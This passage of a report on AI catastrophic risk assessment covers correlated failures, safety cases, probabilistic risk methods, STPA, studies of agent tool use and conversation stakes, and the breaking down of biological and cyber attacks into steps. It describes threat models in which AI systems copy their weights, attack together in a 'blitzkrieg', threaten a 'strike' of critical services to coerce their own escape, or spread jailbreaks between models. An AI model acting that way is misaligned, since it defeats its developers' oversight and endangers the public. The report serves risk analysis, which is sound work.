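| Chance that a given task fails | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
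| Chance of at least one failure | About 1% | About 1% | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least ten failures | About 3 in $10^{27}$ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

*All figures are illustrative and cover one year.*

The intermediate case should worry an assessor most. The shared flaw makes the catastrophe more than a billion billion times as likely, but someone who recorded failures for decades would still see an isolated failure about once a century, just as they would without the flaw. An assessor with accurate estimates for all 10,000 tasks could not detect the difference from them, because the estimates are the same in every column.

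Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues give the rule for two events that may depend on each other:

$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here $P(A\mid B)$ is the chance of $A$ if $B$ happens.

The grid's maintenance agent proposed a dangerous outage once in 500 attempts, and the engineer missed one dangerous outage in 50. Multiplying the two gives one in 25,000, which is right only if the engineer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Suppose the operator replaces the engineer with a second copy of the agent's model, and tests show that this copy misses one planted error in 50. It may still misread a forecast the same way the first copy did. If it misses all of the agent's real mistakes, dangerous outages get past the review once in 500 attempts, as often as they would with no review.

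Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. A language model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

### What a developer's systems could do together

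Clymer and colleagues assess combined risk in two stages. They define a safety case as a structured argument that a deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with a probability below some limit, such as 0.1 percent over a set period. The case covers everything the developer wants to deploy, including the supporting software and staff. In their example, this means the millions of copies of GPT-4 that OpenAI runs and the contractors who review flagged outputs. The developer divides all this into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one copy of a model and the program that monitors it.

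The developer starts with what each subsystem could do alone. If each of $n$ subsystems independently had a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the total probability would be $1-(1-p)^n$, the formula for tasks with equal probabilities. Clymer and colleagues call this model naive, partly because developers react to failed attempts. A developer that caught an AI system trying to copy its parameters to an outside computer would probably watch all similar systems more closely or shut them down.

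Consider a developer that shuts down every system as soon as it catches one clear attempt. A catastrophe then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c$ the chance that the developer catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and another can follow. Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

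$$s+(1-s-c)\,s+(1-s-c)^2 s+\dots=\frac{s}{s+c}$$

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the developer catches one in five, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 percent, however many attempts follow. The naive formula gives 86 percent for 2,000 attempts.

The lower figure holds only if the attempts come one after another. If 2,000 systems acted within the same minute, the developer would have no time to react, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86 percent again. Even attempts spread over months may not be independent, because a system that fails unnoticed can learn how the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting systems make some practice attempts during testing before measuring how often they succeed.

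The developer then looks for strategies that work better for many subsystems than for one. Clymer and colleagues describe three:

- In a "blitzkrieg", many systems attack at once, before the developer can tighten its controls.
- In a "strike", systems that run hospitals, power grids or food supplies threaten to stop working unless the developer helps them escape.
- In a "hivemind", systems pool their abilities to do something that none could do alone, such as developing a biological weapon.

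Developers would struggle to test for risks that no single task contains. A realistic test might require training a thousand AI systems to cooperate in taking over a mock company, which Clymer and colleagues doubt anyone could do. A developer could instead measure how the quality of weapons research changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. It could also monitor messages between systems and estimate how many forbidden ones would get through, since a coordinated attack needs some signal to start.

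A common cause could also make many systems misbehave without coordinating. Researchers have made language models spread a "jailbreak", an input that leads a model to break its rules, from one model to the next. Such an input could spread through a population of systems exponentially fast. It would be most dangerous if the affected systems behaved normally for a while, because the developer would have no reason to isolate them.

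One defence that Clymer and colleagues list is to give systems different weaknesses, so that the same jailbreak doesn't work on all of them. This moves a deployment from right to left in the table above. It makes a mass failure much less likely, but it may make an isolated failure more likely, and someone has to assess every additional model. That would be a poor trade for most products, but it may well be worth making to prevent catastrophes.

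A safety case also covers only one developer's deployment. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe against a deployment only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of that developer's systems. Two companies could each make a sound case without anyone examining what their systems might do together.

### Combining the properties of one system

Probabilistic risk assessment is an older way of combining small risks. Engineers break an accident down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and use diagrams of cause and effect to calculate the probability of the accident. The method became prominent through the Apollo space programme, and a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was its first large-scale use on a complex engineered system. Reactor engineers can list the pumps and valves that might fail, but nobody can break a neural network down into parts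 like these.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of parts with a list of a system's "aspects". These fall into four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances, and the areas of life where harm could occur. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level for this system while the others stay the same, and considers what harm would become possible.

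The assessor can then examine the aspects in pairs, because two aspects together may create a new route to harm, make an existing one worse or change its nature. Larger combinations matter too. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers could plan a sophisticated attack that would be impossible if it lacked any of these.

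Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to collect known or imagined threats for the larger groups instead of going through them all. This is sensible, but it gives the most complicated interactions the least systematic treatment. The matrix for examining pairs is also optional and belongs to the deeper versions of the assessment, so a company in a hurry could finish a simpler version without examining any interactions.

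Wisakanto and colleagues also trace how harm spreads after it leaves the system. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased diagnoses, and the small errors add up as more patients use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group of patients gets worse care everywhere, and doctors gradually adapt their practice to the systems. The local fault becomes a public health problem, a common-cause failure that no single hospital created. A hospital that assessed only its own diagnostic task would see only the first of these steps.

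The framework uses broad bands for likelihood and six levels of severity, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of precision. Its creators prefer wide coverage to depth, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". They also warn that a single number for a whole system hides which kinds of harm it might cause, so they let assessors group scenarios under headings such as infrastructure failure. When the paper appeared, the assessment spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing. Testing would need to show whether two teams that assess the same system reach similar results.

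A deployer could use this framework alongside a task list, since the same aspect may contribute to many tasks. But the framework starts from a particular AI system, so an interaction between a bank's agent and a power company's agent would appear only if an assessor thought of it and wrote a scenario.

### What nobody can yet calculate

Jackson and colleagues listed open problems after a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. One problem is the number of relationships to estimate. A risk model with five parameters has ten possible correlations between pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45. A list of 10,000 tasks has about 50 million pairs. Even knowing exactly how the tasks in each pair are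 related would not be enough to calculate how often hundreds of tasks fail together.

A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on its causes, can avoid much of this work. The assessor represents the shared flaw once and connects it to every task. She then needs only the probability of the flaw and its effect on each task, which is about 10,000 numbers instead of 50 million. This works only for flaws that somebody has thought of. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers who change their methods when defenders respond. And the table of probabilities for an event doubles in size with each yes-or-no cause, so ten causes require 1,024 entries. Jackson and colleagues note that describing the dependencies can introduce new parameters so uncertain that it defeats the purpose of the exercise.

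Missing scenarios make the total too low, just as missing tasks do. Workshop participants thought many current methods might therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to buy, but it can't show that a system is safe.

*Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, argues that we can only add up the probabilities of events someone can describe, and that many harms from frontier AI may be ones nobody has yet imagined. They propose that one team regularly write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance specialists independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Each round would add newly imagined events, so the lower bound on total risk should become more complete over time, but nobody would know how far below the true risk it remained.

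Checking the answer is even harder. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a risk model separately, for example with experiments on how much AI helps novice hackers. They also suggested building several models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the expected damage but both show one safeguard helping more than another, a decision-maker can still use that comparison.

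That kind of agreement deserves some caution. If every model assumes that failures are independent, their results may agree because they share the same mistake.

### Harm that no task contains

Adding up risks more accurately would help when the tasks being combined are each dangerous to some degree. But several writers describe catastrophes in which each task might look acceptable even to a careful assessor.

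Several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that an attacker might combine models that had each passed a safety test. Also, if an attacker could have used either of two models for the same step, removing one of them would not have prevented the attack, so neither model meets the definition.

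Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but she warns against relying on such simulations alone because their results may not carry over to the real world. The attacker's combined plan is itself a task, and an assessor who knew of it would rate it extremely dangerous. Assessments miss this risk mainly because each company sees only its own part of the plan and nobody has the whole list of tasks.

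Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to fit into any list. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust. Once these are fragile enough, a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which civilisation can't recover.

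If the effects of disruptions compound, an assessor can't simply add up their risks. Suppose the chance that some shock causes a collapse in a given year starts at one in 10,000, and each unrepaired disruption raises the current chance by 10 percent. An assessor who rated 50 disruptions separately against the starting chance would find that each one added one in 100,000. Adding these to the starting chance would give six in 10,000. But because the increases compound, the chance after 50 disruptions would be $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times the original, which is roughly one in 85. The assessor would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 20, even though she had listed every disruption and rated each one correctly on its own.

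These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. The example also assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If society recovered from each disruption before the next one, the chance of collapse would never rise above 1.1 in 10,000. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether AI causes disruptions faster than institutions can recover from them. Researchers could try to measure these two rates, which a list of tasks doesn't include.

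Competition can create danger even when every system works well. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts have concentrated too much on misuse and accidents. They want analysts to add a "structural perspective", which means studying how AI and the often competitive environment around it change each other. One of their examples is that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence.

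Suppose a navy uses AI to track submarines, and the system works perfectly. A rival that relies on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack may fear that it is about to lose them and put its other missiles on higher alert. No system has failed or acted outside its task. An assessor could record the higher alert as a side effect only if she studied the rival's strategy as well as the navy's software.

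Competition pushes organisations to give AI systems more permissions, so an accurate assessment of today's permissions may be a poor guide to the risk five years later.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes "gradual disempowerment", an idea from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as humanity losing power very slowly as society depends more and more on AI. It doesn't require a shock or even a visible disruption. For example, a city council might let AI systems draft its budget, then answer residents' letters, then decide planning applications. Each change saves money and the systems do good work. Twenty years later, nobody at the council can do these jobs or judge whether a budget makes sense, so it hardly matters whom the residents elect. An assessor who examined each task when the council handed it over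 might reasonably have approved them all.

All four ideas are supported mainly by argument, and none by a record of catastrophes. A task assessment can still address some of these risks if the assessor considers what would happen if every organisation gave the task to the same system, and whether people could take the task back in ten years. The council's budget would look much less harmless if the form included those questions. But the council can't answer them for every other city or change what those cities do.

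### Looking at control instead of tasks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) divides up the problem differently. It comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). The theory treats an organisation and its technology as a set of controllers, each meant to keep some process within safe limits. In this theory, an accident happens when this control is inadequate, whether or not a part has broken.

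An analysis has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next it draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. It then examines how each instruction could be unsafe, and finally looks for the causes. At the electricity operator, one important instruction is to take a line out of service.

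| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | Staff take a line out while its backup is down |
| Nobody gives it when they should | A damaged line stays in service until it starts a fire |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff take out a second line before the first is back |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A one-day outage runs on into a very cold week |

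To find the causes, the team looks at each part of the control loop. The controller may follow a bad procedure or have a false picture of the process. A sensor may send wrong or late information, or an instruction may never take effect. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts that connect these general causes to particular features of AI. They also point out that an AI system can both control and be controlled. The maintenance agent influences the grid, and the operator's staff are supposed to control the agent. They demonstrated the method on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

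The main advantage over a task list is that the team can find hazards in a system whose parts all work as intended. Suppose a neighbouring company owns a line that can supply the region in an emergency. The agent checks the operator's own lines and the demand forecast, and the engineer checks the agent's proposals. Both do their jobs perfectly, but nobody checks when the neighbour plans to repair its line, because the agent's supplier assumes the engineer does and the engineer assumes the agent does. One week both companies have lines out of service, and one more fault would cause a blackout in the region.

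An assessor who went through the agent's five tasks could easily overlook the missing check, because it is not part of any task. A diagram of the control structure would show that the neighbour's line affects the region's power supply, but that no information about it reaches anyone who schedules repairs. The diagram can also show an engineer who receives too many proposals to read, or a manager who can change the agent's permissions without telling the control room.

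The method takes far more time than listing what one agent does, because the team has to understand the whole organisation, including how people really work. If the operator had five controllers with six instructions each, the table's four headings would give 120 combinations to consider, and each hazard might have several causes. The analysis also produces no probabilities. It can show that both lines might be out together, but not whether this would happen once a year or once in a thousand years, so the operator still needs the earlier calculations to decide what to fix first.

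Barrett and colleagues set further limits on their work. It deals with a simple type of control system in operation, and doesn't fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or settings with no single controller. They don't try to solve alignment or decide whether a developer should train a more capable system, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as people. "Loss of control" also has a broader meaning in this tradition than in most writing on AI catastrophe, since it includes any system outside its safe limits, even if people can easily bring it back.

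STPA therefore fills only part of the gap that task lists leave. It suits failures between people and systems that someone is supposed to coordinate. Competition between countries and a slow loss of human influence have no obvious controller, so a team would have trouble drawing the control structure. STPA is more promising for common-cause failures. For example, an energy regulator could draw a single control structure covering every operator that uses the same model. It would show the supplier's updates as one instruction that reaches all the operators at once, and the regulator could check whether anyone could stop a bad one.

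## What tasks AI is given and how much is at stake in them

An energy regulator can ask the companies it supervises which AI systems they use and for what, but nobody can ask everyone who uses AI. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: the tools that programmers publish for agents, records of conversations, and logs of individual actions. Several studies did this in 2026, and most also tried to rate how much was at stake.

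### The tools that agents can use

An AI agent needs a tool for almost everything it does beyond writing text, such as reading a calendar or sending a payment. Agents usually get these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to other software. Programmers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Stein works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the project is part of the institute's work with the Bank of England.

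A language model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same study, gives 24 percent as the starting point.) Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

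General-purpose tools make it harder to list tasks. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but an agent with a browser might book a train ticket or download malware. Stein warns that if general-purpose tools keep spreading, counting tools will reveal less and less about what agents do.

Downloads are also only a rough guide to use. Figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and an agent may never use a server that someone has downloaded. The calculation counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them would therefore count as 90 percent perception, even if agents used it only to delete files.

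Stein rated the stakes by matching the tools to occupations in O\*NET and taking each occupation's score on one survey question about how workers' decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Scores run from 0 to 100. Occupations below 50 counted as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would predict. That pattern is very weak, since an occupation's stakes score explains only about 3 percent of the variation in how many action tools it has. The number of public servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken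 transfer may be impossible to reverse.

A bigger weakness is that the score describes the occupation, not the tool. It can overstate the stakes, because Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually do the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The score can also understate the stakes. Systems administration gets a medium score on average, but an agent that administers a large hospital's computers could do enormous damage with one wrong command.

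*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, describes a much larger collection of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. Some of the difference is growth, but the studies also selected servers differently. Stein took them from GitHub and one registry, and dropped any without a GitHub star.

The studies also used different standards to match tools to job tasks. Stein had a model find the task that fitted each tool best, even if the fit was loose. Cohere also checked whether the tool could carry out that task from start to finish, and only about 18,000 tools, or 2.6 percent, passed. Of the 923 occupations in the comparison, 419 had no tools at all. Cohere calls the 2.6 percent a minimum because companies don't publish the tools they build for themselves. Including those tools could only increase the number that pass, but it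 could raise or lower the percentage because the total would grow too.

The 2.6 percent figure is low, but it is a poor measure of risk. The test considers one tool at a time, while an agent can combine dozens. Most of the categories of tools that failed consisted of pieces of familiar tasks. A tool can also be dangerous without completing any task listed in O\*NET. For example, one that switched off a power line would fail the test if the nearest listed task were running a whole substation. Cohere does not rate stakes, and it counts what developers have built, whether or not anyone uses it.

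One way to learn more about purpose is to look at "skills", which are written instructions for how an agent should do a particular piece of work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches publicly shared skills to O\*NET tasks and weights each task by its importance to the occupation. This weighting suits a study of jobs, but it doesn't measure potential for harm. Greeting visitors may be a receptionist's most important task, but a mistake in it would endanger nobody. The study also left out 846 tasks because they had no valid importance rating.

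### Conversations and single actions

People also give AI tasks by talking to a chatbot and then acting on what it writes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model judged how hard each conversation's outcome would be to undo, how many people outside would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do, then assigned the conversation to one of four tiers.

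| Tier | Examples in the model's instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes, throwaway code | 20% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for colleagues | 24% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client, a large budget forecast | 44% |
| High-stakes | A regulatory filing, a contract with legal liability | 12% |

*Shares leave out the 34 percent of conversations that had no task with clear stakes.*

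About 8 percent of all conversations fall in the high-stakes tier. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24 percent of its conversations in that tier. The scale treats private matters that affect only the user as less serious than public ones, so personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second from bottom, just above schoolwork, even though bad medical advice can kill.

People were more careful when more was at stake, up to a point. The share who used the AI's output without changing it fell from 21 percent in the ephemeral tier to 13 percent in the high-stakes tier. But substantial reworking was most common in the consequential tier, at 60 percent, and fell to 52 percent in the high-stakes tier, where more users simply asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where people need it most.

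The researchers did fairly little to check the tiers. For each question the model had to answer, they labelled ten conversations from a public collection and compared the results. Agreement began at 56 percent, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100 percent on the same conversations. A perfect score on the examples used to tune the instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the Claude.ai conversations, so they couldn't check those labels.

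Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at much smaller units, 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Each call is one use of a tool by a customer's agent. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. A second rating, for autonomy, measured how independently the agent seemed to be working. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings.

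Most groups had low risk ratings, and only 0.8 percent of the calls looked irreversible. About 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The group with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys. Many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests. The group that involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories had an average risk of 4.8.

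Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions at first and in over 40 percent as they gained experience. They also interrupted it more often, so they may still have been paying attention.

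The three ratings can give completely different results for the same work. Suppose an agent prepares and files a company's tax return in 125 steps. This would probably be high-stakes on Stein's scale, because accounting is a high-stakes occupation, and it would be high-stakes on the scale that Shao and colleagues used, because it is a regulatory filing. But an assessor who rated each step separately might find 124 steps of harmless reading and editing and only one irreversible step, sending the return. That step is 0.8 percent of the total, the same share that Anthropic reports, even though every task of this kind would include it.

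Stein describes financial transactions as an area where agents' potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast. In Anthropic's ratings, agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged only 2.2 for risk. Both assessments could be reasonable, because a single small trade seldom matters much, but thousands of agents selling at once might start a financial crisis.

### Risk scenarios written by a language model

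Studies of how people use AI can't cover harms that haven't happened yet. To try to anticipate such harms, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* uses 8,356 scenarios that a language model wrote about tasks people do on computers in 209 occupations. A scenario might describe a nurse who follows an AI agent's wrong advice, or a manager who gradually stops questioning an agent's reports.

To check the scenarios, the researchers recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, each of whom rated ten scenarios about their own job. Their plausibility ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation saw the same ten scenarios, so the 450 sets of ratings covered only about 100 different scenarios, or roughly 1 percent of the total. For the rest, the researchers relied on another language model, Google's gemini-3-flash, whose ratings averaged 4.81.

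They then had a third model, gpt-4o, rate a random 370 scenarios again. It rarely gave exactly the same score as Gemini, but the two models' plausibility scores fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when one model's average is 4.81 out of 5, almost all its scores are in the positive band, and a second model that rated everything positive would agree nearly every time.

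Plausibility is also a questionable test for catastrophes. Workers can recognise a scenario that resembles something they have seen, but they may find an unprecedented disaster far-fetched even if it is possible. Gemini gave the scenarios an average rarity score of 1.28 out of 5, so most of them were probably familiar kinds of trouble.

The largest category was erroneous actions by agents, with 30.6 percent of the scenarios, followed by the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, with 21.3 percent. In nearly all of the erosion scenarios, the agent helped a worker rather than replacing them, so keeping a person in the process doesn't remove this risk. Only 34 scenarios, or 0.4 percent, described harm to the functioning of society. The researchers attribute this low share to having asked about one job task at a time.

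The model considered more than 2,000 tasks without writing a single scenario about geopolitical or security risks. The researchers added this category only after collecting 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents. The omission is some evidence that anyone who starts from individual tasks will tend to miss the largest harms, though a stronger model or a prompt that asked for extreme cases might have done better.

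The severity labels have similar limits. Half of the scenarios about job losses got the top label, "critical", compared with 19 percent of those about physical harm. Almost none of the erosion scenarios were labeled "critical", and 79 percent were labeled "limited". Each case may well be minor, but if the city council slowly handed its work to AI systems, each step would be rated "limited" even if nobody there could do the work by the end.

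The percentages describe what the model wrote, and *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* warns against treating them as estimates of how often such harms occur. The scenarios are more useful as reminders for people who already know the work. The electricity operator's planners, for example, could read the scenarios for similar jobs and ask whether each could happen on their grid, which might bring to mind a hazard they had left out.

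### What follows for catastrophic risk

None of these scales can distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary serious mistake. In the conversation study, a contract with legal liability would fall in the same top tier as a task that could kill a million people. The O\*NET question combines harm to other people and harm to an employer's reputation in one answer. It also asks what results decisions *usually* have, and a grid engineer's decisions usually have no dramatic results. The 12 percent of tasks that count as high-stakes may therefore include many that could cause a catastrophe, or none.

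Coverage is worst where the danger may be greatest. The Loss of Control Playbook lists critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes environments. Of the 177,436 tools in Stein's collection, only 199 were for managing energy and power systems. Agents could still be common in electricity companies, since an operator would probably build its own tools and keep them private. Armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy. AI companies' internal work is also missing, including tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

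A sample of tool calls can miss rare dangerous cases, and averaging can hide those it includes. If one tool call in ten million could start a disaster, a random sample of 998,481 calls would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing one. Averaging would then hide it, since a group of 10,000 calls in which 9,999 rated 2 for risk and one rated 10 would average 2.0008. Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, and it acknowledges that averages can obscure the most extreme uses.

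The evidence is more helpful on how failures could spread. Agents increasingly have tools that change things, often in places that nobody has restricted in advance. Downloads of these tools are also concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79 percent of them on one of the two registries where Stein could count downloads. A flaw in one popular server could affect many agents at once, whatever tasks they were doing, and rating each task separately would miss this kind of common-cause failure. The share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance also rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, so mistakes typical of one coding model might appear in many servers.

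Better data on dangerous tasks would probably have to come from the organisations that run them. Stein compares four ways to monitor agents and finds that interviews and surveys of regulated companies cover high-stakes uses best, because authorities can require companies to disclose private information. These methods are expensive, and their results arrive months or years after developers publish the first tools. Monitoring public tools could help an authority decide whom to ask. For example, a sudden rise in payment servers might lead a financial regulator to question banks.

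Surveys of companies wouldn't reach people who plan attacks, and the conversation study largely excludes them because Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies before sharing the data with Shao and colleagues. The removed conversations were less than 5 percent of the total, but there could still be as many as 13,000 of them. Removing them was reasonable in a study of how people work with AI, but anyone looking for the first steps of a biological or cyber attack would want to start with the removed conversations.

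## Breaking a biological or cyber attack into tasks

People who plan attacks rarely appear in data about AI use, so researchers instead divide an attack into the steps an attacker must complete and ask how much AI helps with each one. These steps usually all have to succeed before the attack does its full damage, unlike the tasks on the electricity operator's list.

### From a capable model to a catastrophe

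*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* starts by naming a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper treats the ability as a hazard rather than a harm because medical researchers can use it too.

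The next step is to draw a flowchart of one possible scenario. In the biological example, a developer releases a tool for biological design, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release a biological agent. The chart shows where someone could intervene. For example, the developer could limit what the tool can do, or health authorities could prepare to contain an outbreak.

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so in theory AI agents could carry out all of it. Its harm also depends more on the target than a biological attack's does. A break-in at a software company might cost money, while one at a water company could endanger a city. An assessment of catastrophic risk therefore has to include the steps between the break-in and the deaths, which depend more on pumps, hospitals and repair crews than on AI.

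The paper compares the biological pathway with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. AI might give more people the knowledge, but they would still need the equipment.

These flowcharts contain no probabilities, and each covers only one way an attack could happen. They help people decide where to put safeguards, but they can't show whether AI makes an attack ten times as likely or hardly changes the odds.

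### The arithmetic of a 32-step project

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the attacker gets one try at each, and success at one step has no effect on the chance of success at another. If the chance of success at each step is $p$, the chance of completing the project is

$$P = p^{32}$$

An attacker who succeeds at 90 percent of steps will probably fail to complete the attack, but one who succeeds at 99 percent will probably complete it. The last column shows the results if the attacker can try each step twice.

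| Success per try | Whole project, one try per step | Whole project, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Raising each step's chance of success from 90 to 99 percent, an increase of only a tenth, makes a 32-step project about 21 times as likely to succeed. But a single very hard step can cancel this gain. If AI made 31 steps certain to succeed and left the last at 1 percent, the attacker would still fail 99 times in 100.

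Real steps are not independent, partly because the same people do all of them. If half of all attackers are experts who succeed at 99 percent of steps, and half are beginners who succeed at 81 percent, the average is 90 percent at every step, and the formula gives 3 percent for the whole project. But most of the experts would finish and almost all the beginners would fail, so the true figure is about 36 percent, more than ten times what an assessor would estimate from the averages alone.

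Retries can have an even larger effect, as the table shows, but a failed attempt on a guarded network may alert its owner, and a failed experiment may use up weeks and materials. Retries also help less than the table suggests if the attacker keeps failing for the same reason. Detours cause a different problem, because an attacker who finds a way around step 14 is no longer following the assessor's list.

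Some of these errors make the estimate too low, but forgetting a necessary step, such as obtaining equipment, makes it too high.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured AI "uplift" (how much better people do with AI than without it) in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. They used models without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

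The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

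The trial had little statistical power because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model gave an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

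The two results are compatible. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and moving one or two of them between groups would have reversed the comparison. The statistical model also used results from people who completed only some of the tasks. In the cell culture task, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. Both analyses are consistent with a modest benefit from AI or with none.

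The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a good start counts several times. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, a task in which the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, but not get past the hardest point.

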